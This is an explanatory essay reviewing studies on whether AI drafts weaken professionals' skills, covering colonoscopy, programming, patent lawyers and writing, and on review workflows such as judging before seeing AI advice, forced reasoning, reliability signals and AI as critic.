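When an AI tool went down, support agents who had used it for a few months still worked faster than they had before adopting it, which suggests that they had learned from it. Many doctors and lawyers fear that AI will weaken their skills. But "losing skill" can mean three different things, and people often cite evidence for one as if it supported another.

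Experienced professionals may lose a skill (deskilling), and trainees may never gain it. Professionals may also keep a skill but use it less while the tool is there. For example, a doctor may miss a wrong dose in an AI draft even though she would have chosen the right dose herself.

If people have only stopped using a skill, their performance should recover soon after the tool is removed, but not if they have lost the skill or never had it. The experiment in which doctors missed two thirds of the deliberate errors in AI-drafted replies doesn't show which was the case, because nobody tested those doctors without drafts.

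The same person can be an expert in one area and a learner in another. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) gives the example of a professional programmer who starts using an unfamiliar code library. It notes that records of AI use at work come mostly from people who are already skilled, while controlled experiments on learning mostly involve students and novices. Neither provides much evidence about trainees at work, who have the most to lose.

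### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen. Doctors measure their performance by the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which they find at least one adenoma.

In August 2025, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. They looked only at colonoscopies done without AI, and compared the three months before the centres introduced it with the three months after. Nineteen experienced doctors performed the 1,443 procedures, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. HMP Global Learning Network, a medical publisher,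 gives the 95% confidence interval for the fall as 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The Hospitalist reports that after the centres introduced the tool, they randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without it. This makes it unlikely that doctors reserved the AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas. But nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI for those months, so the study compares two periods, and other things may have changed between them.

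A change in the mix of patients could explain the fall. The odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in patients aged 60 or over as in younger ones. If doctors found adenomas in 15% of the younger patients, they would find them in about 39% of the older ones, and the share of older patients would have to drop by about 25 percentage points to lower the overall rate by six points. That seems a large drop for a few months, and the fall remained when the researchers adjusted for age and sex. But adjustment can't remove differences that nobody recorded, and a busier schedule could also lower the rate. Similar centres that had no AI over the same months would have made a useful comparison.

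The fall was larger at centres that had started with higher rates. This surprised the researchers, who took it as a sign that AI can affect even highly skilled doctors. Regression to the mean could also explain the larger fall at those centres, but it doesn't explain why the average fell across all four centres.

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any ability. They may have got used to waiting for a marker to appear and so searched less actively without the tool. The researchers wrote only of "a negative effect on endoscopist behaviour". If detection recovered within days of a centre giving up the tool, habit would be a more likely explanation than lost skill.

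Papers from 2026 still differ on how much the study shows. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) cites it as an example of researchers measuring the harm of relying on AI. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) more cautiously describes the study's results as consistent with deskilling, which is a fairer summary of a before-and-after comparison.

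The result applies to AI drafts only by analogy. The colonoscopy tool does part of the searching by marking images, while a drafting tool chooses the facts and puts them into words. A doctor who reviews drafts may get less practice at deciding what to say, but she may also get more practice at spotting mistakes in text she didn't write.

### Programmers learning something new

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people fail to learn when AI does the work. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. More than half had at least seven years' coding experience. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and a randomly chosen half had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

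The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, but everyone in it finished, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

The gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code fails. People working without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, and Shen and Tamkin think they learned by doing so. The gap is worrying for reviewers, who rely largely on debugging skills when an AI draft is wrong.

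The averages hide large differences between people who used the assistant in different ways. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six groups:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
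| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as those who worked without AI, while the 12 in the bottom three rows averaged about 33%. The two highest scorers first had the AI write the code, as the delegators did, but then asked it questions until they understood the code.

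Two people are too few to base advice on. The participants also chose how to use the AI, so those who asked good questions may have been more curious or more able, and might have learned well anyway. Because access to AI was randomly assigned, the study shows that it lowered scores on average, but not that asking for explanations would have helped the people who didn't ask.

Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, found a similar gap among beginners. They analysed results from 55 computer science students in Sydney who wrote three short programs with either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search. Students with ChatGPT scored 89% on the programs, compared with 69% for the others. But on a quiz straight afterwards, the ChatGPT users scored 41% and the others 53%. Two days later, the quiz scores were 39% and 52%. The ChatGPT users had therefore learned less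 to begin with, and didn't forget any faster.

This quiz measured memory more than skill. Some questions covered general programming, but others covered details of the code each student had submitted. Right after the session, 85% of the students without AI accurately recalled a line of their code, compared with 48% of those with AI. People remember less of what they didn't write, and the students with AI also spent less time on the code, 16 minutes on average compared with 24. Bergh and Vassar cite an earlier experiment in which AI improved Python beginners' code and had no significant effect on what they retained a week later.

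Neither experiment lasted more than a few days. Yao's study is much longer but has weaker controls. It follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. The site doesn't record who used AI, so Yao looked for habits that AI help would tend to produce, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick retries. After ChatGPT came out, users who scored one standard deviation higher on these habits gained about 18 fewer rating points, or roughly 6% of the average gain.

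The difference is small, and the measure is indirect. Someone who sticks to easy problems may also solve them at the first attempt and improve slowly. The spread of these habits didn't coincide with the release of either GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT. Codeforces contests are also unsupervised, so some ratings may reflect AI help during the contest.

Among users who had reached two elite competitions that ban AI and supervise entrants in person, however, habits had no significant link to how fast ratings rose. At one of the competitions, recent entrants who had moved further towards AI-like habits were on teams that scored somewhat higher, though this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.055). Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds, which also ban AI, filter out people who let AI do their practice for them, leaving those who use it as an aid. The qualifying rounds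 also select for talent and ambition, so it's hard to know how much the entrants' way of practising contributed to these results.

### When people learned more with AI

Other experiments found the opposite. In *Coach not crutch* (Lira, 2025), 2,238 people rewrote a badly written job application letter and then took a short lesson on clear writing. Some then practised on a second letter with an AI tool that revised it instantly, some practised alone, and some didn't practise. Everyone then rewrote another letter without AI.

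People who had practised with AI wrote better letters unaided than those who had practised alone, by 0.38 standard deviations. The advantage was just as large a day later. They had also put in less effort, using about a quarter as many keystrokes as those who practised alone. Most people who were shown the experiment's design beforehand predicted that practising alone would teach more.

The size of the effect depends on who graded the letters. GPT-4o gave the main grades, applying the same writing principles that the AI tool had used to revise the letters. When people judged which of two letters was more likely to earn an interview, they chose letters by participants who had practised with AI 54% of the time, compared with 50% for participants who had practised alone.

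Practising alone was also a weak alternative. People who did it wrote no better a day later than people who hadn't practised at all, which isn't surprising after four minutes without feedback. A junior lawyer whose supervisor marks up her drafts gets much more help. Lira therefore ran another experiment, with 2,997 people, in which some practised with comments and revisions from professional editors who had an average of 25 years' experience. The AI group again got slightly higher grades from GPT-4o, while human readers rated the two groups' letters equally, which is a strong result for a tool that costs almost nothing to use.

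In a final experiment, people who could only read an AI-written letter, not edit it, improved as much as those who practised with the tool. This suggests that people learned mainly from seeing examples. That is encouraging for professionals who read good drafts all day, because they can see at least some of what makes a draft good by reading it.

Contractor and Reyes tested understanding as well as style. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen half could use AI, and about two thirds of them did. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, students who had been allowed AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead.

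The tests had only five questions each, so 6.7 points is a third of a question. Some students also cheated on the first test, more often in the group with AI, although Contractor and Reyes calculate that cheating explains at most a modest part of the gain. Access to AI made little difference to the quality of the students' essays at first, but when everyone wrote a new essay without AI a week later, those who had previously been allowed to use it wrote more clearly and kept closer to the question.

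Law students in Minnesota who had started with AI also did better on a later memo they wrote without it, though they may have benefited from better notes rather than better understanding.

### Studying the draft or passing it on

These results conflict less if learning depends on whether the learner studies the AI's answer or just hands it in. Contractor and Reyes classified about half of the AI users as working with the AI, mostly by asking it to explain things, and about a third as having it do the work. The first group's gains on the knowledge test lasted the week. Students who had AI write their essays got better essays on the day, but lost that advantage once they had to write alone. As a group, the students who were allowed AI, including those who didn't use it, spent 12% less time writing than the other students and 10% more time reading and looking things up, which suggests that AI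 freed some of them to study more.

As in the programming experiment, students chose how to use the AI, so these comparisons may partly reflect differences between the students. Yao describes stronger evidence from a study of high school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues, which varied the AI itself rather than relying on students' choices about how to use it. Access to a standard version of ChatGPT raised students' grades on practice problems by 48% but lowered their grades on a later exam without AI by 17%. A version that gave hints improved their practice grades without that loss.

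*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) randomly varied how costly it was to ask an AI for help with logic puzzles. Players who could get help cheaply asked more often and improved least, but the evidence that they improved less than players with no AI was weak (p < 0.10 on a one-sided test, a lenient standard).

The letter writers learned more while doing less, so effort alone can't be the explanation. What they had to learn may also matter. A reader can copy the brevity and layout of a finished letter, but working code doesn't show the errors its author ran into or how she tracked them down. Much professional work is like code. A polished legal memo, for example, shows the argument the lawyer chose but gives little idea of the ones she considered and dropped.

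Instructions and pay probably matter too. Contractor and Reyes told students that the aim was to learn, and paid them partly according to their results. Shen and Tamkin paid a flat $150 and told everyone to finish as fast as possible. A support agent with a target for chats per hour, or a programmer whose company wants twice the output, works in conditions closer to Shen and Tamkin's. Under that time pressure, people may pass on a draft they would otherwise have studied.

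### Patent lawyers after three months

All these learners worked with AI for less than a day, except the Codeforces users, whose AI use Yao could only infer. In *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) followed 133 practising patent lawyers at 11 US firms for three months. They gave a randomly chosen two thirds an AI tool that drafts patent applications, while the rest went without it until the study ended. In *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Google paid for the study and employs six of its seven authors, and that all 11 firms draft patents for Google.

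*AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that lawyers who had the AI tool wrote better drafts, by 0.34 standard deviations after ten days and 0.38 after 90. The graders didn't know which lawyers had used AI. At the end of the study, every lawyer reviewed and corrected an application without AI. Those who had been using the tool did better than the others by 0.32 standard deviations, according to The Signal's newsletter *Human Advancement* (2026).

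That is evidence against deskilling, at least over three months and for this task. But the lawyers with AI may have had an unusual advantage, because they had presumably spent those months correcting drafts, and the test required similar work. The test didn't show whether they could still write an application from scratch as well as before.

The gain went mainly to lawyers with at least seven years' experience, who scored 0.45 standard deviations higher. Junior lawyers had gained the most while they had the tool, but showed no gain on average without it. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports that they had more good results and more poor ones than juniors who had never had the tool. Autor told Lichtenberg that AI was "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer", because only people who already had a foundation could build on it.

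His explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. A summary on a Korean programmers' forum, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), notes that only 24 junior lawyers took the final test, of whom seven had worked without AI. If scores vary about equally in both groups, the margin of error in standard deviations is roughly

2 × √(1/17 + 1/7) ≈ 0.9

The juniors could therefore have gained or lost as much as the senior lawyers gained without the study detecting it. Seven people are also too few to show how widely the scores of juniors without AI normally vary. A third of the lawyers who enrolled didn't complete the study, which may have shifted the results in either direction.

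### A year of drafts, then a test without them

No study described here randomly assigned professionals to work from AI drafts for a year or more and then tested them without drafts. The patent trial comes closest. A longer version would test experienced professionals and trainees separately, before anyone had the tool and again at the end. Participants would write one document from scratch and review another with known errors and omissions. Repeating the tests after a month without AI drafts would help show whether people had lost a skill or were only out of practice.

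Such a study would have to be large. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% significance level, the number of people it needs is about

people per group = 15.7 / (difference in standard deviations)²

Researchers would need about 175 people in each group to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, or 700 in total to test for it separately in experts and trainees. They would need about 1,400 in total to show that the effect on trainees differs from the effect on experts by 0.3 standard deviations. Testing people beforehand could roughly halve these numbers if the first scores predict the later ones well.

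It may be harder to keep a comparison group from using AI than to recruit one. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people who weren't supposed to use AI did so anyway, and about a quarter did in the next pilot despite explicit warnings. Those sessions lasted about an hour, and few programmers would go a year without AI when most of their colleagues use coding agents every day.

A hospital or law firm could instead randomly assign half of its new trainees to get AI drafts from the first day and the other half to get them after a year, then test everyone just before the second group gets access. Employers would have to accept slower work from half of their trainees, but many already delay access for some staff when they introduce a new tool in stages, as the company with the support agents did.

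### Which skills still matter?

Losing some skills may not matter if drafts are always available. A doctor who becomes slower at phrasing a polite reply has lost little if the AI phrases it well. It would matter much more if the doctor no longer thought to ask a patient with constant nausea whether she might be pregnant, a question the Dartmouth physician asked that was missing from the AI draft.

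The skills worth protecting are therefore those a reviewer needs when the draft is wrong, incomplete or missing. A lawyer answering a judge's questions has to understand the argument she signed. A programmer called at night about a crash may have to debug code that neither she nor any colleague wrote.

Trainees' own rules for using AI can depend on skills they haven't yet acquired. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (Bastos and Ribeiro, 2026), 13 Brazilian interns and junior developers described how they decide when to use AI. They mainly considered whether they could check the result. One said, "I only use AI for things I already know how to do." That rule is sensible for a junior developer who has already learned a good deal by hand. But someone who followed it from her first day could hardly use AI at all, and some teams already set deadlines on the assumption that she will use it.

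Some trainees may not get the chance to practise. An analysis by Brookings (2026), a US think tank, argues that today's gains from AI come mainly from experts who developed their judgment before it existed, and that firms now hire fewer juniors because AI does the routine work that used to train them. Yao describes an earlier case in surgery, where robots let an expert at the console operate with less help. Trainees then took part less, and some had to find their own ways to learn.

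People may not need to write from scratch to become good reviewers. Editors can judge novels they couldn't have written, and the experienced patent lawyers improved at reviewing while AI wrote their first drafts, but they had already practiced for at least seven years. Researchers could test how much experience reviewers need by giving separate groups of trainees AI drafts after three months, one year or two years of unaided work, and counting the errors each group catches.

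## Which ways of working weaken the pull of the draft?

Employers can change when a reviewer sees an AI draft, what she has to do before approving it, and what else appears on her screen. Some of these changes make her less likely to follow a bad draft, but they can also lead her to ignore a good one, or they can use up the time the draft saved.

### Who should go first?

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared two workflows among 70 US physicians. Each physician had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases with help from a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. Twenty-seven saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. The other 43 first answered using ordinary resources such as Google and medical databases. They then gave the AI the case and their answers, read its analysis and decided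 whether to change anything.

Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on average. Those who saw it second scored 75% before consulting the AI and 82% after. The AI alone scored 87%. The 3-point gap between the two orders could easily be chance (95% confidence interval, −1.7 to 7.6). But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that affect a patient most directly, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). This is some evidence for showing the AI's opinion first, though the researchers describe the trial as exploratory, and this was one of several comparisons.

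Physicians took slightly longer when they made their own judgment first, at 688 seconds per case compared with 631, but this difference could also be due to chance. It grew to 92 seconds when six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions were excluded.

The order affected the AI's answers too. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 14 cases (48%) when the AI went second, but in only one (3%) when it went first. The researchers made this comparison only after the trial, but a difference this large is unlikely to be chance. When the AI went second, the text it was processing included the physician's answers, though the researchers had instructed it to disregard them.

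A physician who sees her three diagnoses on the AI's list may therefore mistake the overlap for independent confirmation when the AI is partly repeating her own opinion. The 8.9-point gap is also harder to interpret. Physicians who went first may have stuck to their own answers, or they may have received less useful advice because the AI had already processed those answers. Software could avoid the second problem by giving the model only the case and withholding its analysis until the physician has recorded her view.

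### When independence costs accuracy

A reviewer who records her own view before reading the draft has something to compare it with. But if the AI is usually right when the two disagree, sticking to her view will make her less accurate.

Suppose a doctor working alone would get 75 of 100 cases right and the AI would get 87 right. In 20 cases only the AI is right, and in 8 only the doctor is. Her score with the AI's help is

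score = 75 + 20a − 8b

where a is the share of the 20 cases in which she adopts the AI's correct answer, and b is the share of the 8 in which she gives up her own correct answer for the AI's wrong one. The table uses invented values for a and b. Its last row swaps the doctor's and the AI's abilities.

| | Draft first | Own judgment first |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the AI when only the AI is right (a) | 80% | 50% |
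| Follows the AI when only she is right (b) | 60% | 20% |
| Score if the AI is stronger (87 against her 75) | 86 | 83 |
| Score if the AI is weaker (75 against her 87) | 81 | 87 |

In this example, judging first makes the doctor much better at telling good advice from bad. She still loses 3 points with the stronger AI, because it gives more good advice and she turns some of it down. With the weaker AI, she gains almost 6. The best order therefore depends on how the reviewer and the model compare on the task.

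### What radiologists did with a red triangle

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) found a similar trade-off among 19 veterinary radiologists, who each checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's results along with the image, and eight recorded their own findings first. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65%. On the findings that experts were least likely to dispute, the first group was more accurate than the second when the AI was right (96% compared with 94%) and less accurate when it was wrong (62% compared with 66%).

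The experiment also helps separate anchoring from warranted reliance. The AI gave each finding a confidence score, and the software added a red triangle if the score was 60% or more. Findings just above and just below that line had nearly the same evidence behind them, but the radiologists treated them very differently:

| AI's confidence | Reported when AI results came at once | Reported when own findings came first |
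|---|---|---|
| 55–59%, no triangle | 20% | 25% |
| 60–65%, triangle | 48% | 40% |

The radiologists who judged first had settled nearly all their answers before they saw a triangle, so their increase of 15 points must mostly reflect differences between the images. The other group's increase was 28 points, and the extra 13 points are a rough estimate of the triangle's pull. The effect came mostly from less serious findings. When the AI flagged a finding that needed urgent care, the two groups reported it at almost the same rate.

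Radiologists who judged first and those who saw the AI's results at once both averaged about 190 seconds per image, though times varied so much that the study could have missed a real difference. The larger drawback of judging first was that the radiologists then made little use of the AI. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing its results, including about 5% of those that disagreed with it. Yet the AI was 94% accurate, compared with 91% for the radiologists who saw its results at once and 90% for those who judged first.

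Reviewers can also become anchored to their own recorded judgment. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that accountants record a conclusion, their evidence and their confidence before the software shows them the AI's answer. The paper calls it an open question whether this would reduce harmful reliance on the AI or reinforce the accountant's own mistake.

### Why the results conflict

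Other experiments with doctors don't settle which order is better. In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, physicians who received AI advice after making their own diagnosis were more accurate than those who saw it with the clinical information. Those who diagnosed first processed the clinical information more thoroughly and were better at telling correct advice from incorrect. They also benefited more from good advice that contradicted them, unlike the veterinary radiologists, who rarely changed their minds. The physicians thought aloud during the experiment, which may have made them take the advice more seriously than they would at work.

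Whether judging first helps may depend on the difficulty of the case. *The Devil's Advocate* describes an experiment in which 30 specialists in rehabilitation medicine diagnosed swallowing disorders from videos. Judging first helped in cases of medium difficulty but could make performance worse in hard ones. The researchers think the specialists, especially senior ones, felt that contradictory advice threatened their professional identity. If so, judging first may backfire in the cases where a second opinion would be most useful.

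Judging a case before seeing the AI's advice does not fully protect against bad advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists classified 24 cases unaided and then again with AI advice. Their overall accuracy rose only from 63% to 65%. Correct advice raised accuracy by 3 points, while incorrect advice lowered it by 7.

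Experts don't always defer to an AI that goes first. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists read mammograms after either an AI or another radiologist had given an opinion. The odds that they would overturn a wrong opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI. The AI's mistakes may simply have been easier to spot, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that experts trust machines more than colleagues.

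Patients seem to prefer that the doctor judge the case before seeing AI support. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, participants read descriptions of consultations and found this order more reassuring than the doctor having AI support from the start.

### Writing the whole note first

These experiments used diagnoses and findings, which take only a moment to record. Writing a full document before opening the AI's takes much more work. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe*, Talwalkar (2026) reports a study in which first-year medical students at Yale wrote up an examination of an actor playing a patient. Forty-seven volunteers then received an AI scribe's note on the same visit and wrote a second version, using as much of the AI's note as they wanted.

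Raters who didn't know which version was which scored both on ten elements, and nine scores barely changed. The average score for the chief complaint, the line that gives the patient's reason for coming, fell from 69 out of 100 to 60 (p = 0.05). Full marks required saying in that line how long the symptom had lasted, and only 8 of the 47 AI notes did. The students may therefore have left this out because the AI did, though with ten comparisons one such result could be chance.

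The students may have changed little because they had already made up their minds, as the researchers suggest. But no group started from the AI's note, so the study can't show that the order made the difference. The students' own notes were also already good, which left little room for improvement. And because the students wrote a complete note before seeing the AI's, this way of working wouldn't save a doctor any writing.

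A reviewer could instead write a few words before opening the draft. A doctor answering the patient with headaches who flies on Friday might type "Not an emergency. Home blood pressure reading. Settle before flight." Checking the draft against this list would help her notice what the draft leaves out. Writing the list might take 15 seconds. None of these studies tested this method on drafts.

Even reading the task carefully before turning to the AI may help. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a study in which 77 people used a language model whose answers contained plausible misinformation planted by the researchers. Participants who relied least on the model tended to read the task carefully, while those who relied most on it often skipped that step and copied whole paragraphs. The more careful people may have done better with any method, so this doesn't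 show that telling others to read first would have the same effect.

### Making people stop and think

Recording a view first is an example of cognitive forcing, a step that interrupts a quick, intuitive decision and makes a person think it through. Medicine and aviation used checklists and planned pauses for this purpose before Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021).

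In one experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals online and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. When the AI was wrong, people in these three groups chose its wrong ingredient 48% of the time, compared with 64% for those who saw the suggestion at once. The three groups chose the right ingredient in 27% of those cases, compared with 8% for those who saw the suggestion at once.

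People with no AI got the same questions right 49% of the time, so forcing removed only part of the harm from bad advice. It made no clear difference to overall accuracy, which includes the questions where the AI was right. The three forcing designs worked about equally well, although the experiment may have been too small to detect differences between them. The participants were laypeople choosing from short lists, which is very different from a lawyer revising a memo.

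Later researchers have tried asking people to question the AI's work. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people recruited online reviewed AI-written plans and drafts, some with deliberate errors. One group had to identify the plan's assumptions, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth had no extra questions. People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work significantly less often than those who considered changes, but neither group differed significantly from people with no extra questions. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, so a company that chose between the two prompts by staff preference might choose the less effective one.

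Asking for written reasons had a clearer effect in Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), *Think Before You Accept*. Students in a data science course wrote a short research proposal, and GPT-4.1 suggested eight revisions. The researchers had designed four of these to be flawed, for example by citing a made-up theory or recommending irrelevant data. All 129 students in the main comparison accepted or rejected each suggestion separately, and about half also had to explain each decision.

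| | No reason required | Reason required |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |
| Median time, students who didn't accept all eight | 2 minutes | 5 minutes |

The students who had to give reasons accepted at least as many sound suggestions as those who didn't, so they hadn't just become more suspicious. They spent about three minutes longer on the task, or 22 seconds more per suggestion. Someone reviewing a contract can spare that time, but a support agent handling a live chat might not be able to.

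Many of the reasons students wrote were shallow. Some accepted flawed suggestions with comments such as "it's reasonable", and some gave "Not really necessary" as their reason for rejecting every flawed one. Professionals who have to write reasons all day might soon write equally shallow ones, so we can't tell from one classroom session whether the benefit would last.

Requiring students to explain both acceptances and rejections probably mattered, since neither was then the easy option. Some software asks for an explanation only when the user disagrees. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, lists recording pathologists' disagreements with the AI as a common design. Such records help people find the AI's mistakes, but asking for reasons only when someone disagrees makes agreeing less work.

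### Warnings about particular drafts

Software can point reviewers to the drafts most likely to be wrong, rather than slow down every decision. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this approach with 72 physicians trained in using AI. As in the researchers' earlier trial of erroneous advice, each physician had six written cases and could consult AI recommendations, this time from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers deliberately put serious errors in three of the recommendations.

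The design combined a general reminder of how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test with a signal for each case. The signal showed an accuracy rating and a green, yellow or red light based on the average assessment of three language models from different families. Physicians who saw both the reminder and the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9). The signals take only a moment to read, so this looks like an easy way to improve decisions.

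The result may not mean the physicians thought more independently, though. The signals gave them new information about which recommendations were wrong, and some may have followed these signals as uncritically as others followed the recommendations. The trial also can't show how much the reminder and the signals each contributed, because physicians got both together.

Testing with deliberate errors may also make such signals look better than they would in real work. Three good models should often catch a mistake that a researcher inserted, since none of them would have made it. But they may miss an error that they all tend to make, and then a green light would give the reviewer false confidence. A trial using errors that models had made themselves would be a better test.

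A simpler design has the AI mark the passages it is unsure about. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites a study in which people relied less on wrong answers when the AI began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but", although the effect depended on the phrasing. Buçinca and colleagues also showed some people the AI's confidence when it was uncertain, but this worked no better than an explanation alone. The veterinary radiologists could see a score for every finding but still reacted strongly to the triangle at 60%.

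Marks on doubtful passages take little time to read, and the reviewer can use the time she saves on other passages to check the doubtful ones. But she may stop reading the unmarked passages altogether. If 10% of passages are marked and they contain 60% of the errors, a reviewer who checks only those will miss the other 40%. Marks also can't show her what the draft left out.

### Showing the evidence

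*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides remedies for overreliance into those that help people understand how reliable the AI is, such as reliability signals, and those that encourage them to consider the evidence themselves. Linking each statement in a draft to its source is a remedy of the second kind, since a doctor can click on "allergic to aspirin" and hear what the patient said.

Unlike a link, an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. Leaving out part of the explanation may work better. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, partial explanations reduced participants' reliance on incorrect suggestions when they found shortest routes or corrected spelling and grammar. Partial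 explanations suit an exercise, but a lawyer would want the full explanation.

The court assistant tested on law students in Los Angeles quoted the relevant passages from each file, but the comparison group had no assistant, so the experiment doesn't show how much the quotations helped. To find out, researchers would have to give some reviewers the same conclusions without the quotations. They would also need to test practising professionals.

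Links save time only for reviewers who would otherwise search for the source. At ten seconds per statement, a note with 40 statements would take almost seven minutes to check, so most doctors would open only a few links. If they check only the statements that look odd, they may miss a mistake that reads smoothly. And even when the source supports every sentence in the draft, it may contain something important that the draft leaves out.

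### More than one draft

Reading several different drafts could show a reviewer that the first was only one way to answer. A lawyer who sees one memo about breach of contract and another about misrepresentation would know she has a choice. Models can produce some of this variety without special effort. Everett and colleagues found that their model suggested different diagnoses to different physicians for the same case.

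None of these experiments tested professionals with several full drafts, so the benefit is a guess. The extra reading time is more certain, since three memos take about three times as long to read as one. Software could reduce it by listing only the differences between the drafts, such as one reply advising a visit tomorrow and another advising one next week.

The drafts also have to differ in substance. Three versions from the same model may vary in tone but omit the same deadline, and their agreement could falsely reassure the reviewer. Telling the model to argue for different conclusions would create more variety, but it might also make a weak theory look as good as a strong one.

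### AI as the critic

The professional could instead write the first draft and let the AI criticise it. She decides what the question is and which facts matter before the AI can influence her. The largest trial of this approach involved more than 9,600 patients at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. According to University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, a language model analysed what clinicians entered in the medical record, suggested diagnoses and treatments, and flagged possible problems in green, yellow or red. A randomly chosen group of clinicians had the tool, and the others used the same record system without it.

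Experienced clinicians who didn't know which patients' care had involved AI gave higher ratings to the notes and treatment plans from the group with the tool. Patients' health did not clearly differ between the groups. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers say detecting a modest effect on hospital admissions or deaths might take more than 100,000 patients.

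This is unusually good evidence, because it comes from practising clinicians treating real patients. But it shows only that a critic is better than no AI. It doesn't show whether a critic is better than an AI draft, or whether clinicians followed the critic's bad suggestions less often than they would have followed a bad draft.

People can also defer to an AI that critiques their work. In the experiment on written reasons, the students had written their own proposals, and those who didn't have to give reasons still accepted 65% of the flawed revisions. Using AI as a critic also saves no writing time, since the professional writes the first version. That may rule it out for visit notes, where doctors use AI mainly to avoid typing. It seems better suited to diagnoses, legal strategy and other decisions where the thinking takes longer than the writing.

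Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, suggest that language models may save less time than people assume, so there may be less to lose by adopting slower ways of working with them. Across three pooled studies, clinicians working with a language model took an average of 0.4 minutes longer than those without one. The margin of error ran from about four minutes saved to five minutes lost, so some uses may still save considerable time.

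### Planting errors in everyday work

Researchers plant errors in drafts to measure how well people review them, but an employer could also do this routinely. Airports already do something similar with software called threat image projection, which inserts pictures of weapons or explosives into X-ray images of real luggage, then shows the screener whether she caught them. This gives screeners regular practice at finding threats they might otherwise never see, and gives managers a record of how often screeners miss them.

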